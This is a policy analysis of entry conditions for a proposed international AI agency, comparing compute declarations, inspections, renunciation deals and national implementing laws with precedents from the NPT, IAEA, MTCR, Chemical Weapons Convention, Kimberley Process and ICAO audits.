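North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, when it was hoping for Soviet power reactors. Its safeguards agreement should have been in force by mid-1987. The IAEA caused some of the delay by sending it the wrong kind of draft, and North Korea then refused to sign because of the American nuclear weapons in South Korea. The agreement took effect only in April 1992. By then a reactor at Yongbyon that could produce plutonium for weapons had been running for about six years without inspection.

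In its initial report, North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. Inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times, so it had probably made more than it admitted. When the IAEA requested a special inspection of two suspected waste sites in February 1993, North Korea refused, and a month later it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended that decision, announced its withdrawal again in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

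South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and its safeguards agreement took effect about ten weeks later. It had already dismantled its nuclear weapons but did not say so publicly until March 1993. Inspectors had to work out how much highly enriched uranium a plant had produced between the late 1970s and its closure in 1990. South Africa gave them the old operating records and access to former staff, and let them visit sites not listed in its declaration. The inspectors compared the uranium that had entered the plant with the product and the waste, and found the declared total consistent with the records, within the limits of such a calculation.

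South Africa and North Korea accepted the same kind of agreement, but South Africa's government wanted the inspectors to succeed. No entry condition could have made North Korea's government want that. The NPT could have required states to have a safeguards agreement in force before they joined, and North Korea could not then have spent six years as a party without one. But it might have stayed out of the treaty, and then it would have had no duty to admit inspectors in 1993.

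An AI agency would have more trouble than the IAEA in reconstructing past activity. Enrichment leaves tonnes of waste with a measurable composition, whereas a company can delete the logs of a training run and copy the finished model to a few disks. Electricity bills and staff would still provide some evidence, but a condition that depended on a full history of training would be hard to enforce. Counting the chips that exist today is a more realistic starting point.

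### What a compute declaration would contain

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses compute as a proxy for danger. It suggests that states would ideally approve a project based on a detailed argument that it was safe, but researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough for a treaty to rely on such arguments.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed scheme for checking compute declarations. Organisations would declare the large clusters they own. A register of individual chips would help with this but is not essential. Organisations would also declare how they use the clusters, including the training code, the data and the resulting model weights.

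Declaring computing power is much less sensitive than giving access to model weights, because a rival would learn little about how to build a model from a list of data centres, whereas a copy of the weights would give it the model itself. An agency could therefore ask candidates to declare their chips and sites at entry and leave the details of use until later. This would avoid much of the difficulty that Chatham House saw in asking China for access to weights.

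A list of sites carries a different risk, because an enemy could use it to choose targets. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. However, in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that the IAEA had been inspecting, and a year later the European Union said the agency still could not verify Iran's declared stock of highly enriched uranium. The risk would be greater under a treaty like the MIRI draft, which allows attacks on data centres as a last resort.

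Inspectors could check declarations of use without the data leaving the site. The IAEA's model agreement already lets a state keep its most sensitive design documents on its own premises, where inspectors can examine them. Baker and colleagues propose a technical equivalent called *Confidential Computing*. The developer and the inspector both feed encrypted data to a program that each has examined beforehand, and security features in the chip ensure that only the agreed result comes out, such as a pass or a fail. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools. But Baker and colleagues expect attackers to be able to break current versions, and a state with a good intelligence service would have a strong incentive to try.

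The agency would have to answer four questions:

1. Did the declared training and use of models happen as the state described?
2. Did they comply with the rules?
3. Did anyone use the declared clusters for something else?
4. Are there clusters that nobody declared?

A state that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest of these checks. If inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of catching a violation under each of the first three questions but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, the state would build one. The agency would gain almost nothing by raising the 90 per cent to 99 per cent.

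It would gain more from several independent ways of looking for hidden sites. If three methods each had a 30 per cent chance of success and did not share the same blind spots, the chance that at least one would work is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66 per cent.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. States could start using these human checks with fairly little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose loyal staff and watched them closely. The technical layers had unsolved problems when the study appeared, and Baker and colleagues expected that states could get round them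 until research had advanced a good deal.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) called for exercises in which experts try to defeat a proposed system so that its designers can fix the weaknesses. Baker and colleagues repeat the call. An agency could run such exercises on volunteers' data centres before admitting any state, to learn how far it could trust a declaration.

### The missing 8,000 chips

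Suppose that a candidate declares 92,000 AI chips, while suppliers' records add up to 100,000. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, roughly what an H100 manages in a large training run, the missing 8,000 could perform

8,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP

in 90 days. This is about 25 times the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. The chips would pass the limit on the fourth day.

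The gap alone doesn't prove that the candidate lied. Some chips may have failed, and others may be in a warehouse or on a ship. A dealer may have sold some abroad without telling the manufacturer. If the candidate can document 3,000 scrapped chips and 2,000 in transit, 3,000 remain unaccounted for, and those could still reach the limit in less than ten days.

About 320 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. For a state with 100,000 chips, this is about 0.3 per cent of the total, so the agency would need extremely accurate records to rule out a violation by counting alone. The IAEA has a similar problem with large plants that process plutonium. If a plant separates 8 tonnes a year and its measurements are off by 1 per cent, the error is 80 kilograms, or ten times the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. The IAEA therefore uses seals and cameras as well as measurements.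 Unlike plutonium, chips come in whole units, often with serial numbers, so inspectors could in principle count them exactly.

Baker and colleagues designed their checks for activities that use thousands of chips for several months, but even 2,000 chips running for 60 days would perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the MIRI limit. Their methods would suit an agreement with a considerably higher limit, or one that accepted that some smaller violations would go unnoticed.

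Electricity use can help inspectors find undeclared sites as well as check declared ones. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the missing 8,000 chips would draw around 11 megawatts. This is roughly the demand of one mid-sized conventional data centre, so it would not stand out in a national electricity total, but it would be noticeable at a site whose owner had declared it an office or an empty hall. An agency could ask grid companies for a list of customers that draw more than, say, 5 megawatts, remove the known factories and visit a sample of the rest. A state could avoid this by splitting the chips among ten buildings, but it would then have to connect the buildings well enough to train one model, and more people would know about the chips.

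Site visits give the best evidence about known sites. Inspectors could compare serial numbers with the register, look for empty racks and ask where the removed chips had gone. To find an unknown site, they would need a tip or an intelligence report, and the right to enter undeclared buildings. The Additional Protocol added essentially that right in the nuclear field.

Supplier records are most useful for checking states that import their chips, but a record of the first sale doesn't establish where a chip is now, and smugglers have reason to falsify paperwork. The records are less useful for checking the United States and China, the two most important candidates. American companies design most of the world's leading AI chips, so other states would have to rely on records from companies under American jurisdiction to check the United States. China makes some of its own chips and could control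 the records of that production. Both countries might have to open their chip factories' accounts to the agency, or let inspectors examine the factories' machines, before other states believed the totals.

A gap that is tolerable this year may not be later. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If this continued for two years, a cluster of about 900 chips could do what the missing 8,000 can do now. The agency would have to lower its reporting threshold or concede that it could monitor only the most advanced projects.

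### The order of the steps

An AI agency could avoid the NPT's delay by asking for the inspection agreement first. The IAEA already makes such agreements with non-members, who reimburse its expenses under the model text. An AI agency could sign one with a candidate, receive its compute declaration and inspect a sample of sites before the members voted. If the candidate's parliament needed time to ratify, the government could apply the agreement provisionally, as the drafts from the 2026 NPT conference urged states to do with the Additional Protocol. Inspectors would then have a right of entry while the candidate still wanted the members' votes.

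An AI agency should not demand proof that the declaration is complete. The IAEA draws a *broader conclusion* about a state when it finds no sign of diverted material or undeclared activities. Reaching that conclusion takes much more work than checking an inventory. By the European Union's figures, the IAEA had reached it for 75 states with both a comprehensive agreement and a Protocol, and was still evaluating another 63. An AI agency that required something similar before entry could leave almost half its candidates waiting, some of them for years. It could instead require candidates to explain every gap above a stated number of chips and to accept visits to undeclared sites from then on.

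States with few chips would need a lighter procedure. The IAEA's *small quantities protocols* suspend most safeguards duties for states with little nuclear material. The original version went too far, because it also suspended the initial report and the agency's right to inspect. The Board adopted a stricter version in 2005, but 13 states still had the old one in June 2025, and the agency can no longer draw any conclusion about them. For AI, a state without large data centres could send a one-page declaration, if inspectors could check it and the state had to give notice before importing a large shipment of chips. Advance notice would be needed because a company can fill a data centre with chips in months, far faster than a country can build its first reactor.

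Suppliers could support the condition by refusing to ship advanced chips to any state that has not declared its computing power and agreed to inspections. This should be easier to organise than it was for nuclear exports, since so few companies make the chips. Governments would still have to avoid exempting good customers. The United States and China, which have their own chip industries, would probably each open their data centres to inspection only if the other did the same.

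## Would states give up frontier AI development in order to join?

A state that opens its data centres to inspectors can keep training AI. Under a *renunciation*, it promises to stop some or all of that work, which is a much higher price for membership. The promise can take four forms:

- **A ban on everyone** applies to founders and newcomers alike, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention.
- **A ban on newcomers** lets existing members keep what a candidate must give up.
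- **A cap** allows an activity up to a stated limit.
- **A temporary halt** stops the activity until a fixed date, or until members agree that it is safe to resume.

The NPT has elements of the first two, because it exempts countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 and requires them only to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The draft agreement in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would instead hold the United States and China to the same training limit as everyone else. It combines a cap with a temporary halt that could last for decades.

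An equal cap still restricts some members more than others, since a state whose companies have never trained a model with 10^24 FLOP gives up nothing at first. A fixed cap also becomes less restrictive as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP in three years could match one that takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today. This is one reason the MIRI draft also bans some research on better training methods.

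### What disarming states received

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. The programme completed six devices at a total cost of about $200 million, according to Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling. Soon after becoming president in September 1989, F. W. de Klerk ordered a study of how to dismantle them, and technicians had essentially finished the work when the country joined the NPT in July 1991.

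Nobody paid South Africa to disarm. Stumpf explains that the weapons lost their purpose when the threat from Soviet-backed forces in the region receded, and that political reform at home made NPT membership worth having. The country then regained its standing among nuclear exporters, joining the Zangger Committee in 1993 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1995, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004). The Mail & Guardian's *SA the only country to have dismantled its nuclear weapons capability* (2021) recounts that De Klerk also wanted neighbouring states to join the NPT, so that his opponents could not dismiss South Africa's accession as a surrender to foreign pressure.

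Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up. Ukraine's long-range missiles alone carried 1,240 warheads. Snopes' *Did Ukraine Give Up Its Nuclear Power Through the Budapest Memorandum?* (2022) reports that Ukraine asked for compensation for the uranium in the warheads, help with the cost of destroying the missiles, and security assurances. Russia agreed to compensate Ukraine for the uranium, and the United States agreed to help with the cost of destroying the missiles. Under a January 1994 deal, Russia was to deliver reactor fuel over ten months while Ukraine sent it at least 200 warheads, so each side could see that the other was complying before it went further.

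The assurances came in the *Memorandum on Security Assurances*, which Ukraine signed in Budapest with Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States on 5 December 1994, the day it joined the NPT. The three powers promised to respect Ukraine's borders and to refrain from force and economic coercion against it, but they did not promise to defend it. They agreed to seek help from the UN Security Council only if an aggressor used or threatened to use nuclear weapons, and Russia has a veto there. Belarus and Kazakhstan, which had joined the NPT earlier, received the same assurances, according to the Blinken OSA Archivum's *Nuclear Disarmament and the Budapest Memorandum*.

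Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The Kyiv Independent's *30 years ago today, Ukraine traded nuclear arms for security assurances* (2024) describes the bargain as a decision that still haunts Kyiv. When Belarus complained in 2013 that American sanctions broke the memorandum's promise not to use economic coercion, the US embassy in Minsk replied that the memorandum was not legally binding. Belarus has since dropped its constitutional commitment to be nuclear-free, and Russia says it has stationed nuclear weapons there. Kazakhstan has remained at peace and hosts a reserve of reactor fuel for the International Atomic Energy Agency.

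Libya's bargain was different because Libya had belonged to the NPT since 1975 and was secretly violating it. In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi agreed to end the country's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and give up its longer-range missiles. Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention weeks later. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi, and the rebels killed him. That year North Korea's foreign ministry said the West had used the deal to disarm Libya before attacking it.

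This record gives a government reasons both to accept and to refuse if an AI agency asks it to give up frontier development. South Africa and Kazakhstan gave up their nuclear weapons, and no country has attacked them since. Ukraine gave up its weapons in return for fuel, money and security assurances. The other parties could deliver the fuel and money in instalments, but the assurances had to hold indefinitely, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons left to withhold by the time Russia broke them.

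It is also unclear how much the weapons would have helped these states. Russia controlled the launch codes for the missiles in Ukraine, and Ukraine would have needed time and money to take control of them. Much of Libya's enrichment equipment was still in crates. South Africa no longer faced the threat it had armed against. These governments gave up assets they could not use or no longer needed, whereas a leading AI power would have to give up a working industry that its companies are still expanding. The cases are therefore weak evidence that any reward could persuade such a power to do so.

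### The missile regime's entry rule

The Missile Technology Control Regime is a closer example of requiring states to give up a capability in order to join. Seven industrialised countries set up this informal arrangement in 1987 to limit exports of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Its guidelines do not restrict which missiles members may own.

By 1993 the regime had almost four times as many members, and the Clinton administration feared that some governments were joining to get better missile technology from the others. Bertsch and Zaborsky's *Bringing Ukraine Into the MTCR* explains why the administration responded by setting conditions for new members. New rules on trade between members would have required more than two dozen governments to agree. Admission required consensus too, so the United States could impose a condition on its own by refusing to support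 candidates that did not meet it. Under the White House's *Nonproliferation And Export Control Policy* (1993), candidates had to enforce export controls and "abandon offensive ballistic missile programs". The five recognised nuclear powers were exempt, and existing members kept their missiles.

Candidates for the Missile Technology Control Regime that had little to lose accepted the entry conditions. Hungary and Turkey had no missile or space programme of concern. Argentina and South Africa gave up space rockets that were at an early stage. Brazil's rocket programme was further along, and the United States let Brazil keep it. Poland and the Czech Republic destroyed missiles partly to improve their chances of admission, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*.

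Ukraine refused. Its government objected that the regime controlled exports and was not a disarmament treaty, that existing members did not have to meet the condition, and that Ukraine might need the missiles for its defence. A Ukrainian diplomat asked whether the Americans would next demand that Ukraine "give up machine guns". Ukraine had the world's largest missile and satellite-rocket factory, which its president, Leonid Kuchma, had run for about a decade. The factory's workforce had already fallen from 52,000 in 1991 to 34,000 in early 1996.

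In March 1998 the United States gave way and agreed that Ukraine could join the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) while keeping its hundreds of Scud missiles until they wore out, and without ruling out building short-range missiles later (Diamond 1998, *U.S., Ukraine Sign Nuclear Accord, Agree on MTCR Accession*). In a deal signed at the same time, Ukraine gave up its nuclear trade with Iran, including the sale of a $45 million turbine. President Kuchma expected space launches to more than make up for the loss, since MTCR membership would make it easier to work with Western companies and each launch contract was worth at least $40 million.

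From 1979, a separate agreement with the United States limited South Korea's missiles to a range of 180 kilometres. In January 2001 the two governments raised the limit to 300 kilometres (Wagner, *S. Korea, U.S. Agree on Missile Guidelines, MTCR Membership*), and the United States backed South Korea's entry into the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). South Korea also gained access to other members' civilian rocket technology. In 2012 the United States let it build missiles with a range of 800 kilometres, well beyond what the entry rule allowed a new member. The two countries abolished the limits in 2021 (MilitaryLeak, *South Korea and US Agree to End Restrictions*, 2021).

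The entry rule led several countries to end missile or rocket programmes, but the United States relaxed it for candidates with strong missile industries or a dangerous neighbour. An AI agency whose founders kept their own laboratories could probably persuade countries without any to promise not to build them. Applicants with strong AI industries would raise the same objections as Ukraine did.

### What each kind of state would lose

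States with leading developers, above all the United States and China, would lose the most. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. Other members could not compensate these states with access to computing power, because they already have it. The leading states could offer each other only a commitment to accept the same limits.

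The United States and China each have a reason to distrust that offer. In September, Donald Trump said that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)). In China, calls for a slowdown have looked like an American attempt to protect that lead, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Garekar reports that Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, said China had missed the industrial revolution, suffered a century of humiliation and had no intention of missing out again. A halt would require the leading country to stop extending its lead and the other to stop catching up, so a concession that reassured one could alarm the other.

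A state with many chips but no leading developer, such as the United Arab Emirates, could keep most of its business under the MIRI draft, because its data centres could still run existing models. Suppose that it rents out 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, all year round:

100,000 × $2 × 8,760 ≈ $1.75 billion a year.

If a quarter of this income came from training runs that the agency prohibited, and no other customer bought the computing time, the state would lose about $440 million a year. Members could replace much of that income by sending permitted work to the state's data centres. They would find it harder to compensate the state for losing the chance to build a leading laboratory of its own.

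The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft, considers it vital that these chip-rich countries join, and expects most of them to do so because they depend on trade with the United States or China. It also proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research, partly to stop countries outside the agreement from hiring them cheaply.

A state with neither chips nor a leading developer would give up something it cannot do yet. Its promise would still be useful, because a company could otherwise move its research there to escape the rules. The team would offer such states time on members' computers for socially beneficial work, technical help and a smaller share of the costs. But a permanent promise could mean giving up more later. If the computing needed to train a given model kept falling by two-thirds a year and chip prices stayed the same, a model that costs $1 billion to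 train today would cost about $4 million in five years, which many poor countries could afford.

### Whether a promise of access is believable

Members could compensate a state for giving up frontier development by selling it chips to use at home under inspection, renting it time on computers abroad, or letting its people use finished models over the internet. Rented time and online models are the easiest to supervise, but the supplier can cut them off at any time. Members could instead give the state a copy of a finished model, which would be much harder to take back, but the state could then train it further or pass it on, which the agreement is meant to prevent.

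In 2026, the United States gave other countries reason to worry about losing access to American models. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) reports that the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, which led the company to disable both. A government that had closed its own laboratories in exchange for access to those models would have had no domestic replacement.

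South Africa had a similar experience with nuclear fuel. In 1976 the United States stopped supplying fuel for a research reactor there, although the IAEA was inspecting it, and kept South Africa's advance payment until 1981. A 1978 US law then blocked the export of uranium that an American agency had already enriched for South Africa's nuclear power station. The agency still demanded payment for the enrichment, and the dispute lasted until 1984. Stumpf argues that these measures pushed South Africa towards building weapons and lost the United States what little influence it had. He was defending his own country's conduct, and South Africa had refused to join the NPT. But the contracts for both the research reactor and the power station had included inspections.

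A small risk of losing access would make a large difference to what a state should ask for. Suppose that a state gives up a programme worth 10 a year and values each year at 0.9 of the one before. The programme is then worth 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 100 in total. If the state receives access worth A a year, and each year there is a 10 per cent chance that the supplier ends it for good, that access is worth

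A ÷ (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 5.3 × A.

To break even, the state would need access worth about 19 a year, almost twice what it gave up.

The agency could reduce this premium by releasing a state from its promise not to develop frontier AI if suppliers cut off access without good cause. The state would then need little more than 10 a year, provided it could restart its programme quickly. But a state that kept the staff and equipment for a quick restart would worry the other members. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, a state that withdraws would lose its large chip clusters.

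The IAEA owns a reserve of uranium fuel in Kazakhstan, which it can sell to a member whose supplier has cut off deliveries for political reasons. An AI agency could offer a similar safeguard by running data centres in several countries and guaranteeing computing time to members that lost access elsewhere. This would be harder than storing uranium, because chips soon become outdated and a host government could seize a data centre or cut off its power.

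### Prohibition or safeguards

Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, argues that states would not be making a sacrifice, because no country has an interest in a system that could overpower its own security forces. He wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then negotiate a treaty, which members would enforce with export controls and sanctions. If he is right about the danger, a state that gives up superintelligence mainly needs to know that others have stopped too. Compensation matters only if governments believe they could control such a system and gain from it.

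Some legislators want to ban superintelligence. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill that would ban it permanently and create a federal department for AI (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). In Britain, more than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban proposed by Alex Sobel, but the government said a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Also in September, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk made the milder request that the industry slow down, which Trump rejected within two days (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

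Balakrishnan thinks it is too late to halt AI development, and IANS quotes him as saying that he is not a believer in "just putting the brakes on AI". But he called loss of control "a very real risk" and said that nobody, including an AI system's creator, could guarantee control of its kill switch. He wants rigorous tests before release and clear limits on what autonomous systems may do.

Miotti's best evidence is that members could monitor a ban, because the chip supply chain is narrow and large data centres are visible by satellite. He warns that this may change within a few years as training needs less hardware. Balakrishnan doubts that the United States and China would agree to stop, and events this autumn support him. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a channel on AI safety, but neither accepted a slowdown (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*,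 2026). When they met in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

In the meantime, an agency could ask states to give up less. Balakrishnan's limits on autonomous systems would forbid certain uses of AI without stopping its development. He gave the example of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, which Xi and Joe Biden had already agreed in 2024 should stay under human control. Members could also accept a cap on training that would take effect only once the United States and China had accepted it too. No state would then have to stop first, but the cap might never apply. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and after 30 years several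 of them, including the United States and China, still have not.

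## Must national AI law be in place before a state joins, and who pays for it?

A government that accepts a limit on AI training usually has to make private companies obey it, and a treaty alone seldom gives the government the power to do so. In Britain, a treaty does not bind companies until Parliament passes an act. Dutch courts can apply some treaties directly, but the Dutch government would still need a statute to create a regulator, set fines and let officials enter a data centre.

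The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires Britain to declare certain chemicals each year to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The declaration on the past year is due within 90 days of the year's end. These declarations draw on information from industry, universities and government bodies, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. The act makes it an offence to withhold that information. Without the act, a company could ignore the request and Britain would miss its deadline.

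### What an AI statute would have to contain

An AI statute would have to name a regulator, staff and fund it, and specify who reports what. The owner of a data centre knows how many chips it holds but may not know what a customer is doing with them, so the owner should report the chips and the customer should report the training run. The law should also cover training runs that companies carry out on chips rented abroad. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have a similar duty to punish their own nationals for offences in other countries.

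A report can alert the regulator to a dangerous training run but cannot stop it. For runs above a higher threshold, the statute could require a licence before training starts and let the regulator order a halt.

Fines have to reflect the chance of getting caught. If an unreported run is worth $50 million to a company and the regulator would discover one such run in five, the fine must exceed

$50 million ÷ 0.2 = $250 million

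before reporting becomes the cheaper choice. A maximum fine of $1 million might look severe in a small country's law, but a large developer could ignore it. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more.

Companies will resist handing over data unless the statute punishes officials who leak it. Existing secrecy rules may also forbid a regulator from passing a company's data to a foreign organisation, so the statute would need an exception for the agency.

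Existing members should read the clauses on entry to premises in a candidate's law most closely, because a statute can restrict inspection rights that the treaty grants. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998. That law lets the president refuse an inspection on national-security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. The convention contains neither exception. An AI agency that checked only whether candidates had a law would accept a statute like this.

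### Join first, legislate later

The Chemical Weapons Convention does not require a state to pass any law before joining. VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures*, a guide from a non-profit that helps governments draft such laws, explains that a state is bound as soon as it joins and must then pass criminal penalties and regulate private activity. The OPCW lists seven "initial measures" as the minimum for a state with no chemical weapons or declarable plants. They include a ban, penalties, controls on dangerous chemicals and a national office to run the system.

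By 31 July 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect, 130 of its 193 members had laws covering all seven measures, according to OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). Another 36 had laws covering some of them, and 27 had reported none. A year earlier, OPCW (2024) counted 128 members with complete laws. At that rate of two a year, the remaining 63 members would need more than 31 years.

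The gap in national laws is less dangerous than it looks, because the countries with the largest chemical industries have complete laws and 153 members fully prohibit chemical weapons in national law. Most of the missing laws are in small or poor countries. But Syria and Libya have also reported none. Syria joined in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus, and Libya joined in 2004 as part of its disarmament deal.

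The figures also rely on governments' own reports. When a state sends no update, the OPCW generally leaves its old entry in place. Kiribati's law, for example, is listed as "complete" but was last confirmed in 2010. Only nine of the 27 states without a law answered the latest request for information.

Governments attribute the delay to more urgent parliamentary business, elections that bring in ministers who have never heard of the convention, and officials who leave without passing on their files. The Gambia, Niger and Somalia have abandoned earlier drafts and are starting again. Once a state has joined, it has little reason to put the bill ahead of others, even if it isn't trying to evade the treaty.

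### Export controls before admission

The groups that coordinate export controls ask states to have national law in place before they join. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Participants* lists the factors its 48 governments consider when a country wants to join, including whether it has "a legally-based domestic export control system" in force. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses, requires "fully effective export controls". Its 42 members also consider whether a candidate bases its controls on the arrangement's lists, according to a description published by the WTO.

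These groups have good reason to be strict. Wassenaar members tell one another about certain sales they have refused, which could help a new member's companies find customers if its government did not control their exports. The groups can also wait for states to qualify, because they mainly need countries that make or export the goods, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention needs nearly every country to join.

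Neither group has inspectors to check whether a candidate's controls work. Existing members judge the evidence and decide by consensus, and they can weigh the same factors differently for an important candidate, as in the argument over India's application. An AI agency could still use this approach for countries that make AI chips or the machines that produce them, because a member that let its companies resell restricted chips would weaken every other member's controls from the day it joined.

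### The diamond scheme and the Republic of Congo

Governments launched the Kimberley Process in 2003 to stop rebel groups from financing wars with rough diamonds. Under the *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2008), participants must pass laws with penalties that deter smuggling, export the stones in tamper-resistant containers with a certificate, and publish statistics. They also may not trade rough diamonds with non-participants. Any country "willing and able" to meet the requirements can take part.

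Staying out of the Kimberley Process is expensive because its participants account for about 99.8 per cent of world diamond production (UK government, *Conflict Diamonds and the Kimberley Process*). The scheme now has 60 participants representing 86 countries, with the EU counted as one participant (IANS, *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility*, 2026).

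The Republic of Congo joined the Kimberley Process with a law that it did not enforce. *Kimberley Process Gets Some Teeth*, a statement from the campaign group Global Witness, reports that the scheme admitted the country in 2003 because it had passed the necessary regulations, and that nobody checked how it applied them. A review mission in May 2004 estimated that the country was exporting about 100 times as many diamonds as it could produce, according to JCK, a jewellery trade magazine. The surplus came from elsewhere, much of it from the neighbouring Democratic Republic of Congo.

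The chair of the Kimberley Process removed Congo-Brazzaville from the scheme in July 2004, and the European Commission took it off the EU's list of participants. A British minister said the government would consider requests for technical help (Hansard, 2004). The scheme readmitted the country in November 2007 (Kimberley Process, 2007), after what the chair called a "very serious domestic effort" (quoted in Deibert, 2007, *Blood Diamonds No Longer Congo-Brazzaville's Best Friend*).

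Removal seems to have worked here, but the case was easy because the numbers were clearly implausible, the country had few powerful allies in the trade, and its government had consented to the review mission, as the rules require. Participants also find it hard to raise the standard because they decide by consensus. In December 2026, they again failed to agree on a wider definition of conflict diamonds, according to IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition*.

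An AI agency could copy the trade ban and apply it to chips, which customs officers can stop at a border. If the ban also covered rented computing time, cloud companies would have to check where their customers were, and customers could evade the check by renting through a company registered in another country.

### Aviation audits after entry

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 members, sets safety standards that governments must apply to airlines, airports and pilots. It began its universal audit programme in 1999, decades after most members had joined. Auditors use a long list of questions about a country's laws, staff and inspections, and the country's score is the share of satisfactory answers.

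At the end of 2024, countries' average score for aviation safety oversight was 67.71 per cent (ICAO, 2025). They did worst at resolving safety problems (57 per cent), followed by routine surveillance and having enough qualified staff (both about 63 per cent). They scored higher on having a basic aviation law. A country can copy a statute in months, but it may need years to train inspectors who can find a fault in an airline's maintenance records.

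ICAO publishes each country's score in its *Safety Audit Results*, where anyone can compare it with the average. ICAO cannot ground an airline, but foreign governments can, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes its own assessments against ICAO's standards. The FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* places a country in Category 2 if, for example, it lacks the necessary laws.

The United States downgraded Mexico's aviation safety rating to Category 2 in May 2021. Mexican airlines could keep their existing US flights but could not add any, and US airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights under their own names, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico's Safety Assessment* (2021). Mexico had regained Category 1, the top rating, by April 2025. Thailand, which the United States downgraded in 2015, resolved ICAO's main concern in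 2017 but did not regain Category 1 until 2025, according to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025).

An AI agency could divide the work in the same way. It would publish audit scores, and countries that supply chips could stop new shipments to a member with a poor score while leaving its existing data centres alone. Suppliers could impose this partial restriction more easily than a complete ban, so a member would have more reason to expect it. However, Mexico could hardly put the same pressure on the United States, and a chip supplier with a poor score would be similarly hard to punish.

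Auditors also struggle to visit states on schedule. ICAO's safety programme carried out only 20 audits and related activities in 2025 and recorded seven postponements, according to *USOAP Insight* (ICAO, 2026). At 20 a year, it would need nearly ten years to visit every member once, and a result that old would be useless to an AI regulator.

ICAO handles its separate security audits more discreetly, posting serious concerns on a restricted website. At the end of 2024, 24 concerns about 11 countries were still open. An AI agency would need both public and restricted reporting, because publishing a data centre's security weaknesses would help thieves more than it would put pressure on the government.

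### What candidates receive

The WTO has special guidelines for admitting the least-developed countries. Under benchmarks added in 2012, such a country should generally be able to join with tariff ceilings averaging 50 per cent on farm goods and 35 per cent on most other goods. China, once a candidate itself, has provided around $500,000 a year since 2011 for a programme that trains officials from these countries. Comoros and East Timor both joined in 2024, but Comoros took 17 years, so the easier terms did not make the process quick.

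Under the WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since 2017, a developing country can name customs reforms that it will carry out only after it has received help. This is fair to governments that lack money, but a government that doesn't want a reform can delay it by repeatedly asking for more help.

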